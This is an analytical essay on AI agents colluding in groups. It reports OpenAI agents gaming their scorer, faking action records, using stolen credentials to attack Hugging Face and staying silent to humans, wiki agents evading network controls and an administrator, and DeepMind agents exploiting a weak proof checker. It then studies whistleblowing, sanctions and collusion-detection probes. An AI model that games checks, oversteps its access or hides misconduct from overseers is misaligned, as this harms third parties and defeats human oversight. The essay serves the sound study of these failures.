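The successor had no formal authority over the other agents. It could lead because it had time, knew what they had already tried, and sent requests they were willing to follow. When the Hugging Face attack began, different agents took over coordination and divided the work into what they called "lanes".

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

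| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to find something useful, and only a minority mentioned loyalty or an order, which looks more like a common interest than an ideology.

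### Why some agents gave up their own runs

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. They regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any agents that took from the board without contributing. In their reasoning, agents called the others "peers" and the group a "collective".

Some agents went further and risked their own runs. Agents on the board needed to know, for example, what happened when a target program went down, but an agent that took down its own target would probably fail its task. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to try such experiments. One volunteer attempted a risky restart and never returned, and other agents then warned everyone not to repeat it.

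Recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take down its target, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away the remaining budget, "yet continuity and fairness says go". It apparently decided to proceed, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

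The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen their flag by a forbidden route, because they expected the scorer to notice and fail them. A poisoned agent therefore thought it had little to lose. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose such an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain 0.3 in total. An agent that counted the others' scores as heavily as its own would volunteer. One agent with a very large budget remaining reasoned similarly: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

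The group also let agents decline to take part. One agent was the first to propose "trip-wires", scripts that would report how the scorer worked once an agent had submitted its answer. It set one up for its own submission, then estimated that the script had more than a 10% chance of ruining its result and deleted it minutes before submitting. Wijk and colleagues report no criticism from the other agents.

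### Agents that declined or objected

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One wrote that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent apparently treated the others' behaviour as permission, which is closer to conformity than to an agreement.

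Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this malicious, and decided to stay away from it. The researchers quote only the agent's private reasoning and do not report that it told the others or that anyone replied.

Another agent obtained access that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but kept using login details it had no right to use.

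In the clearest case of one agent objecting to another's plan, an agent had found a way to send email from a hacked system and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent called 38148C vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. The objector was not against the attack itself, since an agent of the same name had found the Hugging Face login details and the first way to extract data from the company's servers.

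So the group accepted dissent about methods, at least in this case. The equivalent on the grant committee would be four agents that drop a misleading letter because the fifth objects, but still approve the grant. An objection to the whole project would have been a harder test, and Wijk and colleagues don't describe any agent raising one on the board.

### Vetoes, "poisoned" members and silence

Some accounts of the incident make the group sound much more like a conspiracy that disciplined its members. They mention a veto command, members labeled "poisoned", and an agreement not to tell humans.

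The agents used the words VETO, HOLD and STOP as conventions for managing shared files and systems. A veto applied to a proposed action and could not remove a member. Nothing enforced vetoes. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. In another case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, so another agent announced a countdown, received no objection and replaced the missing file. When the absent agent came back, it thanked the other for taking over. Of the published examples, this is the closest to replacing a member, and it did not involve dissent.

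"Poisoned" described what an agent had seen, not its loyalty. The successor that coordinated much of the work was poisoned. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags, to protect their chances. The label made an agent a target for recruiters, who wanted its help rather than its removal.

The investigation found no evidence of an agreement to keep quiet. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One thought it was not its task to report exposed login details. Others assumed they had no way to report and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

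The silence is still striking. If 1,200 agents had decided independently, and each had a 0.25% chance of reporting, there would have been only about a 5% chance that none reported. But almost all were copies of one model, so they may have stayed silent simply because they shared a disposition not to report.

The agents concealed things, mostly from software. At least 20% expressed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, all of them small tests. When the agents gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer. The investigators rarely found reasoning about deceiving people, and what they found was weak. In one of the stronger examples, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

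### Was any agent excluded for refusing?

Wijk and colleagues do not describe any case in which the agents excluded another agent for refusing. The one agent that took no part in the attack seems to have simply kept away, and the others may never have known that it did.

This is weaker evidence of tolerance than it may appear, because none of the investigators' twelve searches over the full set of transcripts looked for retaliation against agents that refused. Two of the searches, on team structures and on large joint projects, might have found such cases anyway, but the investigators had time to read little of the resulting analysis. They also mention examples of conflict between agents without describing them in detail.

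Refusals may also have been rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Some of the remaining 50 or so may have been busy with other projects. Most of the roughly 500 board members that never joined the attack can't be counted as refusers either, since many had probably stopped running before it started.

The board gave agents few ways to exclude anyone. Any agent that could install software could read and post there, and the investigators found no case in which an agent successfully deleted a message. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. A signature proved that a message came from the same agent as earlier messages under that name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures.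 These agents used signatures to confirm who had approved an action, though a group could also use them to ignore everyone outside a trusted list.

They also had little reason to exclude a refuser. In theory, a group gains most by removing a member that can block or expose it. An agent that quietly stayed away did neither, and with hundreds of others taking part, the group did not need its labour. A real test of exclusion would have required an agent that told the board it was going to alert OpenAI.

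The agents shared a goal, coordinated and broke rules, so the incident meets the first three conditions for the full pattern. It does not meet the fourth, because the known victims were companies and their users rather than dissenting agents.

### The German wiki

A second group of agents used the public internet. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026. It describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on an old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade.

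The agents were doing timed research tasks, usually with five questions. They had a long time to prepare but sometimes only about a minute to answer a follow-up question. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. On 24 May they managed to post to the wiki, and by mid-June they were messaging one another to share answers and ways to get around their restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted a trick for getting past network controls, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked.

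The wiki's human administrator kept deleting the agents' pages. One agent noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The researchers also report that agents impersonated the site's moderators. The agents took these actions against an outsider who stood in their way, rather than a member of the group. The published findings mention no dispute among the agents over whether to cheat.

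The agents' own statements are weak evidence of who ran them, since anyone could post under OpenAI's name. The site's traffic is some evidence that OpenAI did. Internet addresses connected with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. The researchers infer that OpenAI had discovered the board and probably intervened. The timing fits, although visits alone can't show who at the company knew what.

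The researchers accuse OpenAI of noticing the wiki and saying nothing about it. They point out that neither of the August reports on Hugging Face explicitly mentions it, though OpenAI's report acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using a message board on the company's own server around 26 May. The researchers think the wiki agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, agents at OpenAI organised themselves to cheat on at least two kinds of task. But the researchers could see only what the wiki agents posted, not their private reasoning, so they know less about why those agents cooperated.

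### How independent was the investigation?

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The company set the period they could examine and agreed with them on the seven questions in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI requested the analysis and restricted its dates. The inquiry did not cover the agents' earlier use of message boards in training or their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

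OpenAI had shut down the research model and locked it away, so the investigators could not run it. That meant they could not test, for instance, whether its copies would still have joined the attack if another agent had objected.

The investigators also could not read over a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one attacker gave malicious code a harmless-looking description, the first analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because the attacker had the board's approval. The investigators found no deliberate lies, but say they might have missed them. An analyst that sympathises with the majority might also miss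 exclusion by describing pressure on a dissenter as ordinary coordination.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases many others. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgements in drafting and editing.

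Critics argue that an investigation on these terms isn't independent, because the company under investigation chose the scope, edited the result and can decide whether to invite the same people again. Some want investigators to have legal powers like those of transport accident investigators. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and giving them broader data when they asked. The extra data increased their records from about 30% of the relevant activity after the second visit to over 90% by the end.

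Their report also contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, which suggests that the company did not simply remove whatever was unflattering. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, so the outside investigation remains the main source on what the agents were thinking. The restrictions matter most for the question of why the agents cooperated so readily. OpenAI removed some information about how it trained the research model, so no one outside the company can check whether that training taught the agents to put the group first.

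## Agents that object, refuse or report

None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human. But in an experiment that Google DeepMind published in September 2026, 24 of 100 agents objected when others began to cheat. The objecting agents couldn't stop the cheating, and the result has prompted a debate about whether agents should be able to punish one another.

### A hundred agents and a weak checker

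Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same core prompt but different mathematical personas. Their task was to prove 71 statements, ranging from easy exercises to unsolved problems, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

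The agents could post on a public board and send one another private messages. They could also send complaints to a feedback channel, but nobody read it during the run. A shared library automatically published every proof that the checker accepted. The agents were told in the prompt to submit genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to get around the checker would earn zero credit. Once the checker accepted a solution, that problem was closed to everyone else.

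The checker was much weaker than the threat implied. According to the technology site tbreak, it looked for forbidden words, compared each file with a template and confirmed that the code compiled. It did not fully check that the proof established the original statement.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a way to change what a problem's symbols meant, which turned a hard statement into a trivial one. The library published its accepted files, and agents searching them for useful techniques found the trick and copied it. Others learned of it through private messages. Within 27 minutes the checker had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems, or one every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds before.

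Clark, in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, gives the four groups into which the researchers sorted the agents:

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the prompt and used the exploit |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and warned, complained or boycotted |
| Unaware solvers | 62 | Kept working on proofs and never noticed |

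Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 refused to use it, so The Next Web's conclusion that the instruction not to cheat failed entirely seems too strong. A run without the instruction would help to show whether the agents refused because of it.

Some of the converts changed their minds because nobody had punished the cheaters. One wrote that the threat in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Others were losing the race. The agent prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" before it joined them. If the cheaters took the 34 problems at an even pace and in random order, a problem that was open at 12:15 would still be open t minutes later with probability 1 − t/27, so an agent that needed another 20 minutes for an honest proof would have had only a 26% chance of finishing in time.

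### What the objectors could do

Prover-beta looked through the library after losing a difficult problem and found that the proofs there were fake. It told three colleagues in private messages that they had been "swindled", filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and wrote in its journal that it would stop work until someone restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a test file but did not submit the fake proof. It warned everyone on the public board, filed a report and left the simulation. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems.

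Several agents also proposed repairs, such as comparing the finished proof with the original statement in an isolated environment. But *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) points out that the agents could not remove a fake proof from the library, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. An agent also could not stop the cheaters by refusing to join them, as it could stop an alliance that needed its consent.

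The objectors therefore failed to stop the exploit. Clark describes agents that switched from honest work to cheating but none that switched back, although two of those that switched did report the flaw and suggest fixes. The protest had more effect on agents that weren't cheating. Paglieri, quoted in Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*, says that after one agent spoke out publicly, others joined the "resistance" as fast as the cheating had spread.

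None of these accounts describes the cheaters retaliating. They had no tools for it, and little reason to do it while the complaints went unread. The experiment is good evidence that agents will object without being told to, and tbreak reports that the same split appeared in independent runs. It does not show what a group would do to an objector that could get the group disqualified.

### Why these agents spoke up

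The contrast with Hugging Face may come partly from which agents could see the cheating. Anderson suggests that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find their message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, which would explain why none of them tried to report or stop the group. DeepMind's library was open to all 100 agents, so honest ones came across the fake proofs too.

The two groups also had different interests. At OpenAI, a cheat that one agent found could help every other agent pass, whereas at DeepMind each fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents. Prover-beta and prover-phi would have gained from the disqualifications they asked for. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because prover-rho gave up both a ready-made solution and its place in the contest. An experiment could separate self-interest from other motives by giving all 100 agents a joint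 score, so that cheating helped the objectors too.

Prover-phi also guessed that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The guess was wrong if the researchers only wanted to study collaboration, but an agent that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

Paglieri and colleagues' paper, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, says that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". The word "only" is hard to justify from this experiment, which had no group without channels. The library contained the exploit as well as the evidence against it. Without the library, the other cheaters would have had to discover the exploit themselves or hear of it in a message. Publishing accepted proofs after a delay might have slowed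 the exploit's spread and still let the agents audit one another's work.

### Silence is not agreement

The 62 agents that said nothing about the cheating didn't know about it, so their silence was not approval. An agent can also know about cheating and say nothing. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an already approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the project 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. Perhaps it thought the approval settled the matter, or didn't consider dealing with the cheat part of its job.

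Agents may go along with a group even when they dislike what it is doing. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) reports more than 600 simulations in which ten agents talked for 16 turns. An automated facilitator followed a fixed script that escalated from harmless topics to demands for sexual disclosure, shaming, threats of exclusion and tests of loyalty. Agents could speak to everyone, whisper to chosen colleagues or write a monologue that only the researcher could see.

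In the fourth turn of one run in Japanese, the facilitator told agents running on Llama 3.3 70B to describe their sexual desires. Five of the ten wrote a private monologue, and all five expressed discomfort and then gave in. One wrote that "if everyone else is doing it, I have no choice but to comply". By the eighth turn the agents had stopped writing monologues, so even someone reading the private channel would have found no objection there.

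A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent in the same position wrote that the topic trampled on human dignity, but that none of them would get food if no one spoke. In one run, agents running on GPT-4o mini ignored the sexual topic and spent the conversation planning a shared space and listing art supplies. Someone reading only the public record could not tell whether such agents objected, agreed or had failed to engage with the request.

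To compare whole runs, Fukui uses a "dissociation index":

DI = z(private monologue) + z(protective language) − z(sexual content)

Each z is the number of standard deviations a run lies above the average. A run with a z of 1 for monologue, 0.5 for protective language and -0.5 for sexual content scores 2. Fukui interprets a high score as a gap between private ethical reasoning and public compliance. But the formula does not compare each agent's public statements with its private ones, so a talkative group whose monologues matched its speeches could also score high.

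In Llama's Japanese runs, a short list of rules, including one to respect minority opinions, raised the index by 0.8 standard deviations compared with no ethical instruction. Neither the other three models nor Llama in English reproduced the full pattern Fukui was testing for. Fukui calls the Japanese result a replication, but it isn't an independent one, because the hypotheses and the Llama runs came from the same earlier study. In further runs, telling Llama agents that they had a right to refuse made no clear difference to the index, which doesn't count refusals.

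The transcripts are therefore more useful than the index. They give examples of private discomfort followed by public compliance, but not a reliable estimate of how common it is. If three members of the grant committee approve the software project without comment, the foundation can't assume that they all dismissed the fifth agent's objection. One may not have read it, and another may have agreed with it but voted with the majority anyway.

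### Somewhere to report

After the Hugging Face attack, Greenblatt built the AI Contact Hotline, a website through which agents can report misconduct to human researchers. It is meant for agents that can read web pages but aren't supposed to send anything out, so they write their reports into the address of the page they request. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* points out that the agents on the German wiki had posted their messages in a similar way. A second service, Agent Hotline, takes ordinary submissions from agents with full internet access and lets them make their reports public.

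A hotline could help agents like those at Hugging Face that assumed they had no way to report, if they know it exists. It would help less with the agent that thought reporting wasn't its task. DeepMind's experiment also shows that agents may use a reporting channel well and still achieve nothing because nobody is reading it.

*Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* raises two objections. A malicious or faulty agent could flood the hotline with false reports to paralyse legitimate systems, and rogue agents could learn to block their colleagues' access to it. The first problem is worse when misconduct is rare. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 agents misbehave, colleagues report half of them, and 0.5% of the well-behaved agents are falsely reported. The hotline receives 5 true reports and about 50 false ones, so one report in eleven is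 true. The reports would still be useful if someone checked them, but they would be a poor basis for shutting agents down automatically.

### Should agents be able to punish one another?

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome of their experiment "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They mean that the agents recognised the cheating but had no institutions through which to act on it. They recommend graduated sanctions, which start mild and grow with repeated offences, along with procedures for resolving conflicts and a say for the agents in the rules. These recommendations draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries.

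Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation has proposed letting agents act more directly, by cutting off a rule-breaker's resources. In DeepMind's experiment, agents with this power could have suspended prover-theta's right to submit before the trick spread. But a colluding majority could also use it against a whistleblower.

Suppose any k agents acting together can cut off another agent. If c agents are cheating and w are willing to act against them, the rule helps only the honest side when

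c < k ≤ w

With DeepMind's numbers, c is 14 and w is 24, so any k from 15 to 24 would have worked if each side had voted together and the unaware agents had abstained. If the rule had required a simple majority of all 100 agents, the whistleblowers would have had to win over 27 of the 62 unaware agents. At Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined the attack and at most six considered reporting it, so no value of k could have helped those six without giving the attackers the same power. The same is true of the grant committee, where c is four and w is one.

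A vote among agents therefore protects dissenters only when the rule-breakers are the smaller organised group, which nobody can know in advance. Letting each agent exclude others on its own looks no better. Anthropic's three agents with incompatible orders each had enough access to shut out the others, and they often did.

It seems safer if the agents that accuse another agent don't also decide the case. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which agents review one another's findings and a separate arbiter agent decides. An arbiter that is another copy of the same model might share the majority's mistakes, though. Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different model family, and the same reasoning applies to arbiters. The principal, or a person it appoints, should probably decide on lasting penalties, since the agents work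 for the principal.

### Evidence and appeal

The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistaken sanction would do. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, L the loss if a real cheater carries on, D the cost of a short pause and R the cost of removing an honest agent. Suppose that pausing or removing a real cheater prevents the whole loss. A pause is then worthwhile if pL > D, or

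p > D / L

and removal is better than doing nothing if pL > (1 − p)R, or

p > R / (L + R)

If a pause takes ten minutes of the group's work and an unchecked exploit would waste five hours of it, a 4% chance that the accusation is true is enough to justify a pause. Removing the accused agent requires a probability above 50% if losing an honest agent does as much harm as leaving a cheater in place, and above 75% if it does three times as much. When the honest agent is the only one likely to report the others, losing it may do many times more harm than leaving a cheater in place.

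One could therefore let a single agent briefly pause a disputed piece of work, but not let it or any majority remove a colleague. On the grant committee, the fifth agent's objection would hold up payment until someone at the foundation had looked at the budget. A saboteur could abuse this by objecting to everything, so an agent that repeatedly made unfounded objections would have to lose the right to pause work. Someone outside the group should judge which objections are unfounded, because the majority could otherwise call every objection unfounded.

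The number of accusers is a weak basis for permanent action against an agent. If 24 copies of one model have all read prover-rho's warning, their accusations are not independent, and the agents in Emergence AI's town voted to kill a colleague because of a false claim. Prover-rho's test file was better evidence than its angry message, because an arbiter could run the file and see whether the checker accepted a fake proof. Many accusations can't be tested so cleanly, such as the claim that an agent obstructs the group's decisions.

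A right of appeal is of little use to an agent that can't contact anyone, and a sanction that cuts off internet access also cuts off the hotline. The accused agent should keep at least one channel to a person, and its logs and memory should stay intact until that person has heard both sides. Suspension is easier to reverse than deletion if the sanction was a mistake. These safeguards take time, which is a real objection when an exploit can spread in 27 minutes, but temporarily pausing the agent can stop the damage during the appeal.

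The power to punish is riskier still during reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. In *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché (2026) make an argument they label speculative, that agents could help colleagues whose behaviour they prefer and hinder the rest. This would affect which agents complete tasks and earn rewards, and so what the next version of the model learns. The agents might lose little reward of their own by doing this, so training would not necessarily discourage it. The foundation can replace an excluded committee member with a fresh copy that raises the same objection. If Khoriaty and Riché are right, a model trained among colleagues that punished objectors might no longer raise it.

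## How to tell collusion from conformity or instruction

Suppose the foundation finds that four agents on the grant committee marked the fifth agent's objection as answered when nobody had answered it. The four may have agreed to do this, conformed to one another, acted alike because they are copies, or followed an instruction in their prompt. To find out which, an investigator has to change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

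| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Close the channels the agents could have used to arrange it | They stop acting together |
| Conformity | Hide what the others did, or show a false tally | They act separately, or follow the false tally |
| Similarity | Run each agent alone | They still act alike |
| Instruction | Delete the sentence from the prompt | The behaviour stops |

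These tests can mislead. Anthropic's seller agents kept matching prices after losing every direct communication channel, because they could still read the public listings. The causes can also combine, as when one agent follows an instruction and three others copy that agent.

Running the agents separately shows how often they would agree without communicating. As an invented example, suppose each agent approves 70% of applications, and all four agents on a committee approve 65% of the time. If they decided independently, all four would approve only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so the committee's rate looks suspicious. But if four copies that never communicate all approve 60% of the time, contact between the agents accounts for only about five percentage points.

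Chen used changes of this kind to study favouritism. When agents still favoured their own group without seeing group labels, Chen also gave the candidates new names. The favouritism then fell to about zero on 14 of 15 OpenAI models, because the agents had been recognising individuals. Chen also gave GPT-6 Astra parts of a history in which each group favoured itself. The model favoured the insider by 0.2 points after seeing only its own past choices and by 5.0 points after seeing only everyone else's, which points to conformity rather than its own habit.

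### Comparing choices with messages

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what a group of agents does with what its task requires. The agents divide up software tickets, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. They talk first and then choose, and the researchers can score any combination of choices.

Let F be the score of the whole group, x\* the choices it makes in ordinary operation, and S the suspected coalition. The coalition is collusive by at least Δ if

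F(x\*) − F(x_S, x_−S) ≥ Δ

Here x_S stands for the choices the coalition made, and x_−S for fixed baseline choices by everyone else. If the group ordinarily scores 100 and the coalition's choices lower this to 88, the loss is 12.

Incompetent agents would also cause a loss, so the researchers look at which agents bear it. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it. If each insider has a regret of 1 point and each outsider has a regret of 5, the advantage is 4.

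A language model, GPT-5.4, also reads the messages and scores them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion), using three sets of questions. Its ranking of transcripts correlated fairly well with human raters' rankings (0.67) when the question was simply whether collusion had occurred, but less well (0.37 and 0.42) on the two questions about influencing or manipulating other agents.

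In the main test, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and no hint that they should collude. Across 19 models, this raised the message score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose on 11 models, close to the nine or ten expected by chance, and the average rise of 0.31 was indistinguishable from zero (−0.52 to 1.19). The channel therefore clearly changed the agents' messages but had no reliable effect on their actions.

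The messages are also doubtful evidence of collusion. In one of the researchers' examples of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplication. This is what the group's task called for. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more opportunity to talk.

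The best evidence of unprompted collusion in actions comes from GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers retested with 50 pairs of runs. The private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 points (0.07 to 4.30). But they picked this model because its effect looked large in the first test, so the result needs replication.

When the pair was instructed in the prompt to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose on 15 of the 19 models. Even then, some agents planned to collude but did not follow through, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A pair running on Kimi K2 passed up better options even when it was allowed to choose first. Messages in which four committee members plan to sideline the fifth would therefore not prove that they did so.

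A group's total score can also hide what happens to one member. In a scheduling experiment, several agents were told to claim falsely that one colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated the claim, the more the others believed it, but the group's score was less affected. An investigator looking for exclusion should therefore measure the targeted agent's results as well as the group's.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

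Colluding agents sometimes leave no evidence of collusion in their messages. In one environment studied in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones by their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

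NARCBench contains 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as hiring, medical ethics and research funding. Each scenario has a case, two options, an honest mandate for the committee and a motive for collusion. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders are instructed to push the other. The probes are trained on the committee scenarios, then tested on other tasks, including code review and a blackjack game with colluding players.

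The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the blackjack game, the best method for each of four models reached 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts after seeing a few examples from the committees, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games. The probes' success carried over only partly to cases where agents had not been instructed to collude.

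In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) explain why the near-perfect scores may be misleading. Every colluder in NARCBench was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They reused the 50 scenarios and added agents that resemble colluders. Some receive the same instruction but decline to collude. Others coordinate honestly in a private channel, or openly prefer the colluders' option. In each run, three to eight agents discuss the case for four rounds and then vote.

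The first pitfall is that a monitor may see the result of the vote. A rule that flags votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it. For language models that judged the transcripts, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

The second pitfall is detecting the instruction to collude rather than the collusion itself. The published type of probe scored 0.46 at telling agents that colluded from agents that were instructed to but declined, which is no better than guessing. Another detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from its published description, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners.

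A probe trained with decliners among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but the decliners' prompts also contained a note saying that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the model's input, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The same test gave 0.75 on a code-review task and 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models. The fall may be partly because the probe was not trained on inputs without these passages, so the test probably exaggerates how much the probe relied on the instruction.

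The third pitfall is in comparing probes with monitors that read only public messages. When false alarms were limited to 1% of honest discussions, the best probe caught 86% of attempts at collusion, while the best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5%. But in 57% of attempts, most of which failed, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote, so any monitor of public messages had little to detect.

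Some information about the agents' decisions does remain. In another test, all the agents received the same invitation to collude, and each chose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices could still separate colluders from decliners after the researchers removed the instruction, with a score of 0.73. It was a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts at the same 1% limit.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Probes separated these agents from honestly trained ones with a score of 0.995, but the probes might have detected some other effect of the training.

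Reading messages can work better than probing when agents collude openly. Shi, Zhang and Yang studied pairs of agents that negotiated a way around a reviewing rule. On these pairs, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89. If a probe flagged four members of the grant committee, it might be only because all four had read the same hostile instruction. We would still need to check their messages and actions for evidence that they had agreed on anything.

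### How many collective effects survive better controls?

Chen's caution about collective effects in agent societies is based largely on *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose September 2026 version covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. The audit's evidence is narrower than Chen's claim about "most" such effects.

The researchers checked each simulation against six principles. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and remember what happened. The prompt should not steer the agents towards the result, and the agents should not be able to guess what the experiment is about. Claims about people should be checked against data on real people. The researchers found that 91.1% of the simulations broke at least one principle. Six recent models, shown only the instructions, correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases. They also rated about half the prompts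 as steering agents too much, but these ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

A study that breaks a principle can still reach the right conclusion, so the researchers reran five experiments with better controls. One had tested whether agents come to believe fake news, but its prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Another had tested whether agents form alliances according to the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When agents had to infer friendships from conversation, the share of groups that fitted this idea fell from 61% to 34%.

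Conformity also weakened when agents heard their peers' opinions in a discussion instead of reading a count of their answers. In a fourth experiment, messages passed along a chain became distorted faster when the prompt no longer included a request for accuracy. The fifth result, about how social networks grow, still held.

Four of five is a worrying result, but the researchers chose experiments that steered the agents or had an easily guessed purpose, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all 576 results would disappear. Some of the effects also shrank without vanishing. The audit examines whether agents can stand in for people, and it exempts studies concerned only with how a group of AI agents behaves. Identical agents, which are a flaw in a simulation of human society, are normal in a swarm.

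The principles on steering and guessing still matter for research on purges. Emergence World can be criticized for steering its agents, because its tools and roles encouraged conflict. An agent that guesses it is in an experiment about purges might also do what it thinks is expected.

### An experiment that could show a purge

None of the experiments so far separates hostility to a dissenter's beliefs from irritation at the delays the dissenter causes. A version of the grant committee experiment could do this. Four agents would read shared notes from fifty earlier applications, written to treat support for open-source projects as a matter of principle. The notes would not mention enemies or who belongs in the group, since that would be close to an instruction. Other committees would get neutral notes of the same length.

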